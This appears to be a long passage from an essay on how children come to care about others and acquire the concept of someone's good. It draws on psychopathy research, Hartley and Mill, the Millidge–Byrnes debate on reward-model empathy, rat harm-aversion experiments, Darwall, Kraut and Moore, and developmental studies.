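Psychopathy is the usual example of knowledge without concern. Psychologists call people psychopathic if they are persistently callous, manipulative and impulsive. In the 1990s, James Blair and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders did as well as other offenders at working out what characters in stories were thinking. But their skin sweated less than other offenders' when they saw pictures of people in distress, and about as much when they saw threatening pictures. In 2010 Alice Jones and colleagues compared boys with psychopathic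 tendencies to boys with autism. The boys with psychopathic tendencies had no particular difficulty taking another person's perspective but said they cared less about how their victims would feel. The boys with autism had more difficulty with perspective-taking but reported about as much concern as other boys.

Part of this separation comes from how psychologists define psychopathy. The standard checklist gives points for callousness and lack of empathy, so people with high scores would be expected to lack concern. Their knowledge of other people may also be impaired. Reviews of many studies have found that people with psychopathic traits are somewhat worse at recognising fear and some other emotions. In 2018 Lindsey Drayton and colleagues reported that psychopathic prisoners could take someone else's perspective when a task required it, but were less likely to do so automatically.

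The same may be true of sharing pain. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men while they watched videos of hands touching affectionately, hurting or rejecting each other. The offenders' brains responded less in areas that are active when people have such experiences themselves. When the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the videos felt, most of the difference disappeared. The offenders could apparently share other people's feelings to some extent but usually didn't. The scans don't show whether they also wanted the person with the injured hand to feel better while they were trying to share the feeling.

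## Whether concern can arise from learning about one's own rewards

Hoffman's theory can explain how Ben comes to tell Anna's distress from his own, but not why he still minds hers afterward. Ben learned to avoid the stove from rewards, and every reward he has ever had was his own. Some writers think such learning produces concern anyway, because the value Ben puts on his own pleasure and pain spreads to Anna's. Others think further learning would soon undo that spread, so people must be born with something more.

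### Hartley's nursery and Mill's miser

The English physician David Hartley gave an early account of this kind in *Observations on Man* (1749). He thought that our more complicated pleasures and pains grow out of bodily sensations by association. When two things often occur together, the idea of one calls up the idea of the other, along with some of its feeling. When children grow up together, what makes one of them miserable usually makes the others unhappy too. If a parent is ill, for example, they all have to keep quiet. A child therefore comes to link other people's misery with his own, and their happiness with his own pleasures. Eventually their happiness pleases him even when he expects to get nothing from it. Hartley concluded that wholly disinterested benevolence exists and that it arises through association.

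In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill used money to show how a means can become an end. Money is worth no more in itself than a heap of shiny pebbles, and people first want it for what it buys. Yet a miser wants to have it more than he wants to spend it. Mill was explaining how people come to love virtue for its own sake, but the example also fits Hartley's theory. Ben might at first want Anna to be happy because she shares her toys when she is in a good mood, and later want her to be happy even when he gets nothing from it.

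It is less clear that such a wish would last. A miser's banknotes can still buy things, even if he never spends them. If the government withdrew them from circulation, he would probably soon stop hoarding them. In chapter 3, Mill worried that moral feelings produced purely by education might give way to "the dissolving force of analysis" as people became more reflective. He therefore did not rely on association alone, and thought that concern for others would survive because human beings naturally want to be in unity with one another.

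### Millidge's theory of spillover

The machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge proposed a modern version of Hartley's account in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). Hartley's child correctly learns that other people's misery tends to come with his own, whereas in Millidge's theory the learner mistakenly extends the value it assigns to its own experiences to those of others.

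Ben's brain builds a model of the world that represents each situation as a pattern of activity. His learned reward model uses these patterns to predict how good or bad a situation will be. "Ben burns his hand" and "Anna burns her hand" have a lot in common, so their patterns should be similar, and a reward model that generalises smoothly gives similar values to similar patterns. Once the reward model has learned that it is bad when Ben burns his hand, it also predicts something bad when Anna burns hers, although her burn doesn't hurt him. Ben's brain could avoid this mistake by storing every concept twice, once for Ben and once for other people, but Millidge points out that this would take at least twice the storage and twice the experience.

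If Millidge is right, people should feel more empathy for others the more similar they are. He cites large studies in which people empathised less with a species the longer ago its ancestors separated from ours. Nearly all mammals and birds should also show some empathy, because their brains combine a general model of the world with a learned reward model. Psychopathy should involve a wider problem with learning about rewards, and Millidge notes that psychopathic people often learn poorly from punishment. The theory should also apply to artificial agents that learn in this way, and researchers have since tried to train language models to represent themselves and others more similarly.

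These predictions don't give the theory much of an advantage. Hume also expected people to sympathise more with those who resemble them, and anyone who thinks evolution favoured helping relatives would expect the same. A further prediction is hard to test. Millidge suggests that more powerful brains may empathise more widely because they generalise better, but adds that they may also draw finer distinctions, which could narrow their empathy.

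### Anna's cookie

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to help make artificial intelligence safe, replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that a brain that can learn to value two similar foods differently should be able to do the same for its own meals and a friend's. Tofu and feta look alike, but nobody who has tasted both likes feta because he likes tofu. Eating tofu yourself and watching a friend eat it are also easy to tell apart, since only eating it fills you up.

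A small example with invented numbers shows how this would happen. Suppose Ben's reward model adds up three numbers, for "cookie eaten", "by Ben" and "by Anna", which all start at 0. Ben eats several cookies, each of which brings a reward of 1. "Cookie eaten" and "by Ben" are present every time, so they split the credit equally and each rises to 0.5. When Anna then eats a cookie, the model adds 0.5 for "cookie eaten" to 0 for "by Anna", and the spillover is the resulting prediction of a 0.5 reward for Ben.

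But Ben gets no reward from Anna's cookie, so the error is −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, "cookie eaten" falls to 0.4 and "by Anna" to −0.1. Ben's next cookie is then slightly better than predicted, which raises "cookie eaten" to 0.42 and "by Ben" to 0.52. If the children keep taking turns, the value of Anna's eating falls from 0.5 to 0.32, then to 0.22 and 0.15. After ten turns each, it is about 0.02. The table shows where the numbers settle, and what would happen if Ben had an inborn reward of 0.3 whenever Anna enjoyed herself.

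| What Ben has experienced | Cookie eaten | By Ben | By Anna | Value of Anna's eating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only his own cookies | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Anna's cookies too, with no reward for him | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Anna's cookies too, with an inborn reward of 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.57 | −0.13 | 0.30 |

In the second row, "cookie eaten" is still positive, so the two situations share part of their code. The number for "by Anna" cancels out that positive value. Byrnes accepts that the ideas of one's own happiness and another person's overlap permanently in the brain, but he denies that this overlap is enough to make anyone care. He also accepts that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, though he doesn't expect the pleasure to last five minutes.

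Flinching may be an exception. Millidge thinks that a separate system predicts bodily reactions and makes us wince when somebody else is hit. In the discussion after his own essay, Byrnes explains why learning might not remove such a reaction. Tensing your stomach takes almost no effort, so if there is a 2 per cent chance that a blow is coming, it is worth tensing 50 times to be ready once. The brain may therefore be very slow to correct such false alarms. That would explain why Adam Smith's onlookers pull back their legs. It is harder to explain this way why people give up money and sleep for one another, because they lose much more by doing so and the brain would have more reason to correct the mistake.

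### Two ways of keeping the value

Some readers of Millidge's essay raised this objection, one of them using chocolate as an example. He replied that people do lose some empathy with age and with repeated exposure. Where they keep it, he thinks the brain may use the spillover as an input to another region, which might check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then supply a real reward or punishment. His essay describes context shaping empathy in this way. For example, in recordings of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents, the brain responded at first to the pain of people on both sides. Later in the same response, activity fell for the other side and rose for the adolescents' own.

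The first part of that response is difficult for a theory of pure spillover. These adolescents had well over ten years to learn that a stranger's injury doesn't hurt them, and their brains still responded to it, so something must have kept the response going. But a mechanism that supplies real rewards for other people's feelings is an addition to the learned reward model, and on this point Millidge and his critic agree more than their titles suggest.

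The cookie objection does not apply to Hartley's account in the same form, because the child he describes does benefit from other people's happiness. If Anna's good moods bring Ben treats worth 0.2 on average, the value he puts on her good moods will settle at 0.2, with no error left to correct. But that value should disappear when the treats stop. Byrnes recalls that he was not allowed to drive as a child, and that he started without hesitation as soon as he was old enough. Adolescents are also notorious for not caring whether their parents are well and happy, even though they still depend on it.

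Matthew Barnett defends something like Hartley's view in the discussion of that essay. He argues that in a society with working laws, most people learn that hurting others is against their own interest. They come to hold this as a moral principle, not just practical advice, so they don't abandon it as soon as circumstances change. Byrnes answers that using a bookmark is also nearly always a good idea, but nobody thinks it wicked to do without one. Barnett then suggests that people treat a rule as moral if others have taught it to them as moral, and perhaps if following it makes them easier to trust. This may well be true, but it assumes that people are disposed to take such teaching to heart, and Byrnes thinks that disposition is inborn. Barnett also doubts that concern for strangers is strong enough to need much explaining, since few people will sacrifice much to prevent a distant genocide.

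### An inborn reward for sympathy

Byrnes set out his own theory in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He divides the brain into parts that learn, such as the cortex, and parts whose wiring is largely inherited, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The inherited parts produce the basic rewards, for instance by making pain bad and food good when we are hungry. They could also reward Ben for Anna's happiness, but they face a difficulty, because they have no access to what the cortex's patterns mean. No gene can specify which pattern in Ben's cortex will come to stand for "Anna is in pain". Byrnes suggests that the brain gets round this in four steps:

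1. A face or a voice sets off an inborn detector, which signals that Ben is attending to another person. With experience, merely thinking about Anna sets it off too.
2. For a fraction of a second, Ben's attention moves away from the feelings in his own body. If the idea of pain is active in his mind at that moment, it comes from what he sees or believes about Anna.
3. Ben's own pains have trained another part of his brain to predict displeasure whenever the idea of pain is active. It now does so.
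4. Because the detector is on, the hypothalamus and brainstem treat this displeasure as Anna's. If Ben regards her as a friend, they produce a negative reward. If he regards her as an enemy, they produce a positive one, and he enjoys her misfortune.

Unlike in the cookie example, the prediction in the third step isn't unlearned, because this predictor learns only while Ben is attending to his own body. Anna's burns therefore don't correct it, even though they never hurt him. The reward in the fourth step is real, so his reward model has no error to unlearn, as in the last row of the table. Byrnes adds that the reward is larger when the other person seems important. Most people feel friendly towards both a neighbour and a boss, but react more strongly to the boss's moods.

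In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes calls the result "sympathy reward" when it concerns a friend's feelings in general, and explains why it can occur when the friend is out of sight. Evolution could build a detector for a large spider in front of you, but not for one you know is behind the sofa. If spiders were unpleasant only when you saw them, you would learn to shut your eyes to feel better. The brain therefore has to generalise before it produces the reward, so that the thought of a hidden spider is unpleasant too. In the same way, Ben can feel bad about Anna's burn when she is in another room.

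Byrnes observes that sympathy reward encourages people to ignore suffering as well as to relieve it. They can shut their eyes or think about something else. They may also persuade themselves that the victim is an enemy, is unimportant or is doing fine, or they may stop seeing the victim as a person. Byrnes is puzzled that people ever keep looking. He suggests that they do so partly because they want others to admire them as compassionate, and partly because anxiety makes it hard to look away.

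This sounds more like personal distress than concern, and Batson would ask whether Ben's ultimate goal is Anna's relief or his own. Byrnes distinguishes the reward, which is a signal in the brain, from the desire it trains. A child who finds sugar rewarding comes to want cakes, and need not want signals in his brain. Similarly, sympathy reward could lead Ben to want Anna to feel better as an end in itself. The distinction is reasonable, and it allows real concern to arise from Ben's own rewards. But if the reward can equally well train him to leave the room, the theory needs those other motives to explain the women who stayed to take Elaine's shocks.

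Hartley's associations may also fit into this theory. Byrnes suggests that people come to regard someone as a friend partly because good things happen when that person is around. Anna's sharing her toys would then help determine whether Ben sympathises with her, but it would not give him the ability to sympathise.

No one has found the circuit. Byrnes guesses that the detector for other people is in the middle part of the hypothalamus, and he describes the four-step proposal as speculative and "oversimplified at best". He still called it a sketch in a new version of the paper issued in May 2026. The proposal's main advantage over the spillover theory is that it explains why concern should persist as people gain experience.

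### Wanting Anna to get what she wants

Kaj Sotala, whose theory of human values appeared earlier, makes a simpler proposal in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023). He notes that people can hardly do anything together without predicting one another. Two people moving a table usually go to the right ends without speaking, because each can tell what the other would prefer. Even a servant who hates his master has to predict his master's wishes. Sotala suggests that the only thing caring about somebody adds to this ability is that the thought of her getting what she wants becomes rewarding.

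A friend of Sotala's collected dolls. He had no interest in dolls, but he was glad when she found a new one. This fits mature concern better than simple spillover, in which Ben would be pleased when Anna gets what he likes. Pleasure at Anna getting what she likes would also lead Ben to find out when her tastes had changed. But Sotala doesn't explain how the extra reward arises or why learning doesn't remove it. An inborn reward for sympathy could provide that explanation, so the two theories are compatible.

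Fulfilling Anna's wishes would include letting her touch the stove. Sotala acknowledges that we overrule young children when we think they will later be grateful, and that cultures differ about when this is right. He also warns that such a motive might extend only to one person or a small group.

### Rats that spare their neighbours

Millidge's theory depends on the brain using similar codes for one's own pain and another's. Brain scans of people have not settled whether it does. Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, recorded from individual cells in rats that watched another rat receive electric shocks. Of the 59 cells that responded to the other rat's shocks, 28 also responded when a laser painfully heated the watching rat's own paw or tail. Only 3 of those 28 responded to a tone that the rats had learned to fear, so most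 were not reacting to just anything alarming.

The researchers then trained a program to estimate the strength of the other rat's shocks from the activity of 69 cells. Without further training, it could also estimate the strength of the laser. A program trained on the rat's own pain couldn't estimate the other rat's shocks unless the researchers limited it to 11 cells that responded in both situations. So the codes overlap only partly. When Carrillo and colleagues used a drug to silence this area, rats froze less at another rat's shocks but just as much at the tone.

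This supports the first half of Millidge's argument, which Byrnes accepts. They disagree about what happens with experience, and the recordings provide slight evidence on that question. Across the area as a whole, the response to another rat's shocks was weaker in the last five trials than in the first five, while the response to the rat's own pain did not decline. This pattern would be expected if the brain were correcting an error. However, the response to the tone also declined, even though the rats froze at the tone slightly more as time went on. A weaker response in these cells therefore doesn't prove that a rat minds less.

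A rat's choices are better evidence of what bothers it. In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues, 2020), 24 rats could press either of two levers for a sugar pellet. Once each rat had shown a preference, the researchers made its preferred lever also shock a rat in the next compartment. Nine of the 24 clearly switched, using that lever 25 to 80 per cent less than before. Only one of 14 rats switched when neither lever delivered a shock. None of 8 rats switched when the neighbour received just as many shocks at times unrelated to the lever presses, so the switchers were apparently responding to the effect of their own action.

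The rats would give up one extra pellet to spare a neighbour a shock, but not two. They did so for strangers as well as for cage mates, and more if they had experienced shocks themselves. When the researchers silenced the anterior cingulate cortex, the rats no longer avoided the harmful lever, though they could still change their behaviour in other ways.

Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues found that most of the switching happened on the first of three days, with little change after that. If the rats had disliked the lever only because of a spillover that vanishes within minutes, they should have gradually returned to it. Even rats that avoided the lever had some chance to learn that the shock left them unharmed, because the researchers made every rat press it twice a day, in trials where it was the only lever available. But six presses may not be enough to unlearn a strong aversion, so a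 longer experiment with more forced presses would be a better test.

Even a lasting aversion may not be concern. The rats had received their own shocks in the compartment where the neighbour now sat, so they may have taken its squeals as a sign that they were in danger too. Or they may find squeals unpleasant from birth. Byrnes cites evidence that rats free a trapped companion only if the two are on friendly terms, but he accepts that an inborn liking for happy squeaks might explain much of rats' helpfulness. Christian Keysers, who helped lead the lever experiment, says in Neuroscience News' *Rats avoid to hurt other rats* that nobody knows whether the rats' motive was selfish.

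*Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress* describes a task in which pressing a lever always brought a rat food. Different sounds signalled whether the press would also shock the rat itself, its neighbour or neither. The neighbour's distress affected the rat's dopamine release. This connects the distress of others to the system that learns from reward, as both Millidge and Byrnes would expect.

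### Learning on someone else's behalf

In 2016, Patricia Lockwood and colleagues asked people in a brain scanner to choose between symbols that were more or less likely to produce a reward. In some rounds the reward went to the participant, in others to another person, and in others to nobody. Participants learned to make good choices for the other person, though more slowly than for themselves. Those who scored higher on empathy learned faster for the other person.

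Lockwood's team fitted the participants' choices with the same kind of correction formula used for Ben's burns. When participants chose for someone else, activity in the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a region low down near the front of the brain, tracked the prediction error for that person's rewards, but it did not track prediction errors when they chose for themselves. In the cookie model, a learner who registers only his own rewards has no reason to get better at feeding Anna. These participants did get better at choosing for the other person, as if that person's reward counted as r.

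This fits an additional reward for others' benefit better than a leftover mistake. It doesn't show that the reward is inborn, because the participants were adults who had been praised for generosity all their lives. They may also have been trying to do well at the researchers' task. A person can carefully track someone else's winnings without caring about them.

Children's development provides another way to compare the theories. If concern were only a spillover, it should fade as children discover that other people's pleasures and pains aren't their own. But it grew in the infants that Davidov and Paulus studied. A defender of spillover could answer that babies must first learn enough about people for the codes to overlap. That might delay the peak, but by the age of four Ben has watched other people eat several thousand meals, none of which made him full, so his concern should be fading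 by then if it is only spillover.

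## What the concept "good for someone" contains and where it comes from

Even if Ben's concern for Anna lasts, he may have no concept of what is good for her. If he has the concept, he can think that the stove is bad for her even while she is happily reaching for it and believes it is harmless. He can think that her medicine would do her good even when she is away at her grandmother's and he can't see her face. He can also think about what is good or bad for people he doesn't care about, just as a poisoner has to know what is bad for his victim.

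Philosophers disagree about the source of this concept. On the self-first account, Ben learns what is good for himself and then puts other people in his own place. In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), Stephen Darwall argues that care comes first, even when people think about their own good. Richard Kraut (2007) holds that plants, like people, have a good, so the concept can't depend on anybody's feelings.

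### Putting Anna in Ben's place

Locke's definition becomes the self-first account once "us" can stand for anyone. Ben learns from his burn that the stove is bad for him. He then notices that he can replace "me" with "Anna" in "bad for me", just as he can in "taller than me". This would explain why he means the same thing by "bad for" when he talks about Anna as when he talks about himself, and why his own burn helps him predict hers.

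The burn gave the stove a negative value in Ben's mind, but that value doesn't include whom the stove is bad for, so he has not yet learned "bad for me". A creature that had never considered anyone else's likes and dislikes would have no use for the words "for me", because it would think of things simply as good or bad. Strawson's argument about pain seems to apply here too. To think of the stove as bad for him in particular, Ben must already be able to think of it as bad for somebody else. A defender of the account can accept this and say that Ben learns to add "for me" and "for her" at the same time, perhaps when he finds that someone else likes the broccoli he hates. But then Ben starts with only his own feelings, and he gets the concept of what is good for him no earlier than the concept of what is good for others.

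The concept of "good for me" that Ben extends to Anna must mean something other than "what I want", since Anna wants to touch the stove. Darwall argues that what people want and what benefits them can differ in one's own case too. A depressed man may prefer to stay in bed while admitting that he would be better off going out with friends, because he can't see why that should matter. Someone who loathes himself may even count the benefit as a reason to stay at home. And if whatever people valued automatically benefited them, they could sacrifice themselves for something only through weakness of will.

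A four-year-old has little grasp of what brings pleasure in the long run, even in his own case. This is a problem for the self-first account if it defines "good for me" that way. When Ben spat out his syrup, it was his mother who thought the syrup would do him good. He may well have first met the concept when she told him a fact about himself that he could not see.

### Moore's objection to "my own good"

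The English philosopher G. E. Moore thought that "my own good" had no meaning independent of absolute goodness. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argues that the thing I get can be mine, and so can my having it, but the goodness of either cannot. When I call something my own good, therefore, I can only mean that it is good absolutely that I should have it, and then everyone else has as much reason to aim at my having it as I do. Moore used this argument against egoists, who hold that each person's own happiness is the only good thing. On his reading, they contradict themselves by claiming of many different things that each is the only good thing.

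Christopher Heathwood (2003) points out in his review of *Welfare and Rational Care* that Moore denied only that welfare is a separate kind of value that cannot be reduced to unqualified value. Moore did not deny that people's lives can go well or badly for them.

The obvious reply is that "for" can express fit rather than ownership. A shoe can fit Anna and not Ben. Anybody can check the fit, and it isn't Anna's private possession, but it would be odd to conclude that the shoe must fit absolutely. Kraut understands "good for" in roughly this way. He also reverses Moore's explanation. According to a review of his book *What is Good and Why*, he finds it unclear what someone means by calling a thing simply "good", and holds that whenever it is good that something happens, this is ultimately because it is good for someone.

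Darwall's example of a depressed man provides another reply to Moore. The man says that going out would be better for him and asks why that matters. On Moore's analysis, he should already have his answer, since he has just said that his going out would be good absolutely. Darwall thinks, surely rightly, that the man is mistaken about his worth but does not contradict himself. Moore could insist that the man contradicts himself without noticing, but he would have to say the same of everyone who understands the man's question.

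Moore's argument shows that the concept "good for me" does not by itself establish egoism. The concept leaves open whether other people have a reason to promote my good, a question that also concerned Sidgwick when he wrote about universal good.

### Whether care comes first

Darwall defines a person's good by way of the people who care about her. Heathwood's formulation of the definition is roughly this:

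Something is good for S if and only if anyone who cares about S should want it for S's sake.

"Should" here means that wanting it is rational or makes sense. The words "for S's sake" also matter, because someone can want another person to do well without caring about her. Mill's miser came to want money for itself by association, and Darwall observes that Ben could come to want Anna's happiness in the same way. If she then suffered, he would be frustrated, as he would be by any other failed wish, but not sad on her behalf. Hartley's theory of association would therefore have to explain more than a wish for other people's happiness.

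The definition also applies to Ben's own good, which is what anyone who cared about him, including Ben himself, should want for his sake. This explains how the depressed man can know what would be good for him without wanting it. Someone who sympathises with him will think that he matters, whereas imagining how he feels leads a person to share his sense that he is worthless. For Darwall, the man's good is what makes sense from the sympathetic person's point of view.

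It also explains a disagreement that facts alone don't settle. Darwall imagines a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies, when it has sold 12. Two friends could agree on every fact about his sales and his mood but disagree about whether the illusion is good for him, much as people disagree about Nozick's experience machine. Darwall thinks they can only be disagreeing about what to want for his sake.

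The most serious objection to this account is that it is circular. Darwall can't use the psychologists' definition of concern, because it includes the words "fare well", which already express the concept he is defining. He replies that he doesn't need a definition, since care is a natural psychological state that we can recognise and refer to without one. We explain why someone wants Anna to do well by saying that they care about her, never the other way round.

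Heathwood answers with a dilemma. If caring about Anna means, in part, being disposed to want her to fare well, the definition is circular. If it doesn't, a person could care deeply about Anna without any wish that she be all right, which Heathwood finds as hard to conceive as a married bachelor.

There may be a position between these two. Researchers could rate concern from babies' faces without deciding whether a six-month-old has a concept of welfare. A baby who cares about someone might want particular things, such as for her crying to stop, without thinking of them as "her good". The concept would come later, when the child begins to ask which of these things he ought to want. Care would then always involve wanting things that matter to a person's welfare, but we could identify care without mentioning welfare. This makes Darwall's account look less circular, though it still relies on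 "should", which Heathwood complains that Darwall never explains. It also requires a lot of a four-year-old. When Ben shouts that the stove is bad for Anna, he would have to be thinking, in some form, about what it makes sense to want for her.

Heathwood's other objection is that Darwall gets the explanation backwards. We should want Anna to keep her hand off the stove because a burn would be bad for her, but Darwall's account implies that the burn would be bad for her because we should want her to avoid it. Darwall could reply that we should want this because a burn would hurt and damage her hand. Calling the burn bad for her would then mean that these facts give anyone who cares about her a reason to want her to avoid it, and would not add another reason.

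Darwall's theory concerns what the concept is, so it does not strictly require children to care before they acquire it. To have the concept, they only have to know what a caring person would want. The psychopathic offenders described earlier are therefore not a problem for the theory, even though they seem to know what hurts people without minding much.

### What is good for a ficus

Kraut starts from the fact that we talk sensibly about what is good for plants and animals. Water is good for a ficus, but the ficus has no point of view from which water could seem good. As the review of *What is Good and Why* explains, Kraut takes "good for" to mean the same thing whether we are talking about a ficus, a poodle or a daughter. Something is good for a living thing if it suits that thing and serves it well. Different things are good for each of them because they are different kinds of creature.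 Flourishing suits a living thing, and it means growing up and using one's natural powers. For human beings these include thinking, feeling, perceiving and getting on with others, as well as physical abilities.

On this view, Ben doesn't have to begin with pain to understand what is bad for Anna. He often learns from pain that something is bad, but a burn would also damage her hand. Paul was born unable to feel pain, but it would be strange to say that his broken bones were therefore not bad for him. Someone who believes that only pleasure and pain matter can answer that broken bones keep people from enjoying other things, but Kraut's explanation is more direct.

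Kraut also uses small children to argue against theories on which a person's good depends on what she wants. A toddler's desires are too simple to determine her good. The reviewer gives the example of a toddler who wants to swallow a marble and throw herself from a great height. If the theory requires plans and goals instead, it doesn't apply to her, because she has none of the right kind. *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, by Lin, makes a similar argument about newborns. Theories that require a sophisticated mind are false of newborns, and Lin concludes that we should think such theories false of adults too. The view that welfare is pleasure avoids this problem, because newborns can feel pleasure.

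A harder question for Kraut is why someone should care about flourishing if it doesn't appeal to her. Suppose Anna has a great talent for the violin but hates playing it. If her good consisted in getting what she wants, she would at least see why it mattered to her. Kraut can reply that she isn't flourishing when she plays, because flourishing includes enjoying using one's powers. But he accepts that a person can have reason to develop her powers even if no actual or idealised desire of hers favours it. In *The Limits of the Explanatory Power of Developmentalism*, Sobel questions whether Kraut's theory explains both which things are good for us and why they are.

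Kraut's relation also seems to leave out any reason to care about the thing that benefits. Warmth and moisture may be good, in his sense, for the virus flourishing in Anna's lungs, but nobody has to want anything for the virus's sake. Darwall can also allow that things are good for plants, but for a different reason. He suggests that things can be good or bad for a species or a natural place if we can sensibly care about it for its own sake. For Kraut, a ficus in an empty house needs water whether or not anyone could care about it. Kraut's account therefore better explains how Ben can know what is good for something, while Darwall's better explains why that knowledge would matter to him if he cared.

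### Taking on another person's goals

These philosophers' accounts suggest different places to look for the concept in children, though none of them was trying to predict when children acquire it. It would count against the self-first account if babies understood one person acting for another's benefit before they had any concept of their own good.

Lindsey Powell proposes something close to this in *Adopted Utility Calculus* (2022). Many psychologists think infants expect people to seek the greatest utility, the reward from reaching a goal minus the effort of getting there. Powell suggests that infants also notice when one individual consistently takes on another's goals and needs, and that this is their first concept of a social bond.

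Suppose Anna wants a ball from a shelf. The ball is worth 5 to her and climbing up costs 4, so her utility is 1. If Ben pushes a stool over, climbing costs her only 1 and her utility rises to 4. Pushing the stool costs Ben 1. Let w be the weight he gives to her utility compared with his own. Then the stool is worth pushing if

w × (4 − 1) − 1 > 0

so w must be more than a third. A baby who watched Ben push the stool, and who saw no other reason for him to do it, could infer that he gives Anna at least this much weight. If he had kicked the stool away to thwart her, w would be negative.

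Adults seem to reason in roughly this way. *The Representation of Third-Party Helping Interactions in Infancy* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra, 2023) describes an experiment by Tomer Ullman and colleagues in which a model of this kind predicted people's judgements of animated characters better than simple cues such as how close the characters were. But Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues think nobody has yet shown conclusively that infants reason this way. Babies might understand helping only as making something possible that was impossible before. In that case Ben's stool wouldn't count as help, because Anna could have climbed up without it. Or they might see two people working together towards one goal, without thinking that either is acting for the other. Experiments with babies usually show someone who tries and fails, which makes it hard to tell these possibilities apart.

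*Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (2024) suggests that older children do take into account how hard a task is for another person. Some evidence also suggests that infants think about particular relationships rather than general kindness. In *Infants Infer Social Relationships Between Individuals Who Engage in Imitative Social Interactions*, infants did not expect someone who had imitated one individual to be kind to a new one. Powell's proposal predicts this, since Ben may take on Anna's goals and nobody else's.

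If Powell is right, the finding supports Darwall's account over the self-first account, because babies would understand one individual's benefit through another's attachment to it. The self-first account could still be partly right, though, because babies may learn from their own actions how much effort actions take. In 2013 Amy Skerry and colleagues found that three-month-olds expected a person to reach efficiently for an object only if the babies had practised picking things up with sticky mittens. Taking on Anna's goals is also not enough for having a concept of what is good for her, because some of her goals are bad for her.

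### "Good", "bad" and harm without a rule

Children aged two to five often call people and their behaviour good or bad. Cole Wright and Bartsch (2008), in *Portraits of Early Moral Sensibility in Two Children's Everyday Conversations*, found that both children tended to talk about what other people did and were like, usually to approve or disapprove, express feelings, or give and ask for reasons. These conversations don't strongly favour any of the three accounts. The self-first account might lead us to expect the children to talk more about themselves, but two children are a very small sample, and a child who calls Anna bad for biting is judging her as a person, not saying what would benefit her.

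Judgements about harm come closer to the concept. Elliot Turiel distinguished moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, from conventions, such as where to sit at snack time. In 1981 Judith Smetana asked preschool children about pictures of both kinds of offence. The children considered the moral offences more serious and were more likely to say these would still be wrong without a rule against them. In later studies, children often explained such judgements by saying the victim would be hurt.

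Darwall and Kraut would both expect children to treat Anna's pain as a reason in itself, and a defender of the self-first account can say that the children remember how it felt to be hit. The children were also judging what one person may do to another, which is different from judging what is bad for Anna, since she could burn herself without anybody doing anything wrong.

### Chocolate and carrots

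The clearest evidence that children distinguish what someone wants from what is good for her is that they sometimes refuse her request. In 2013 Alia Martin and Kristina Olson let 58 three-year-olds examine working and useless objects. The useless ones included a dried-up marker and a toy phone (Nicholson, *Three-Year-Olds Know Better*). When an adult who wanted to pour some water asked for a cracked cup, children tended to hand over an intact one. The BPS Research Digest (2013) reports that they gave the useless object if it would serve for some unusual task, so they did not simply dislike giving people broken things. *When kids know better* (2013) adds that they warned an adult who was about to use something unsuitable.

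These children put the adult's goal before her request, but the goal was still hers. She wanted water and would presumably have thanked them for the better cup. Anna, however, wants to touch the stove, and Ben thinks she shouldn't. Martin, Lin and Olson, in *What You Want Versus What's Good for You* (2016), tested five-year-olds on this kind of conflict, between what someone wants and its consequences. Each child saw a recording of another child, whom they believed to be in a different room, asking for chocolate. In half the groups that heard this request, the recorded child's mother said that chocolate always made him sick, and he agreed. In the others, she said only that he had been sick. The children then sent him either chocolate or another snack. Each group had 20 children.

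| Other snack available | Sent chocolate when it was harmless | Sent chocolate when it made him sick |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit snacks | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Carrots | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

Most children overruled him when they had something else nice to send, but not when the alternative was carrots. They weren't just sending what they would have liked themselves, because when a recorded child asked for carrots, 15 of 20 other children sent them. Martin and colleagues conclude that five-year-olds weigh a person's wish against what will happen to him if he gets it. When asked to explain their choice, only 4 of the 15 who sent fruit snacks mentioned that chocolate might make him sick, although every child asked about the mother's warning remembered it. Children can apparently act on a person's good before they can say much about it. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the children may also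 have wanted to avoid blame.

The result counts against any account on which children equate what is good for someone with what he asks for. Darwall could point out that the children did what a caring parent does. He says that a toddler's dislike of broccoli matters to his parents only as a sign of what is good for him, such as how miserable he will be if he has to eat it. A competent adult's wishes also matter in their own right, which Darwall attributes to respect rather than care. Kraut could say that chocolate doesn't suit this boy. A defender of the self-first account could say that the children remembered being sick.

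Martin and colleagues leave open whether the children were deciding what was best for the boy or predicting what would make him happiest in the end. One could find out by repeating the experiment with chocolate that would damage his teeth without his ever discovering it or suffering any pain or inconvenience. If children sent him the chocolate, their concept of his good would look like an extension of their own pleasures and pains. If they sent the fruit snacks, it would already include something more than pleasure and pain.

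## How concern spreads from particular people to everyone

Ben can think that a burn would be bad for a child on the other side of the world without caring much whether she gets one. So far he has cared about people he knows, much as the toddlers in Davidov's study helped their mothers more readily than the experimenter. Yet many adults send money to people they will never meet, and say that a stranger's suffering matters as much as a friend's. Shared feeling can't easily explain this, because we share some people's feelings much more readily than other people's.

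### Needles and football fans

In 2009 Xiaojing Xu, Shihui Han and colleagues scanned the brains of 17 Chinese and 16 white students as they watched videos of a needle piercing someone's cheek or a cotton bud touching it. In both groups, the anterior cingulate cortex responded less to the needle when the face belonged to the other race, although the students rated the pain about the same for both races. *Racial Bias in Neural Empathic Responses to Pain* (Contreras-Huerta, Baker and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar pattern in other studies. In the Society for Neuroscience's *Imaging Study Shows Decrease in Empathic Responses to Outsiders* (2009), the neuroscientist Martha Farah asked whether the brain was responding to race itself or to how similar the other person seemed.

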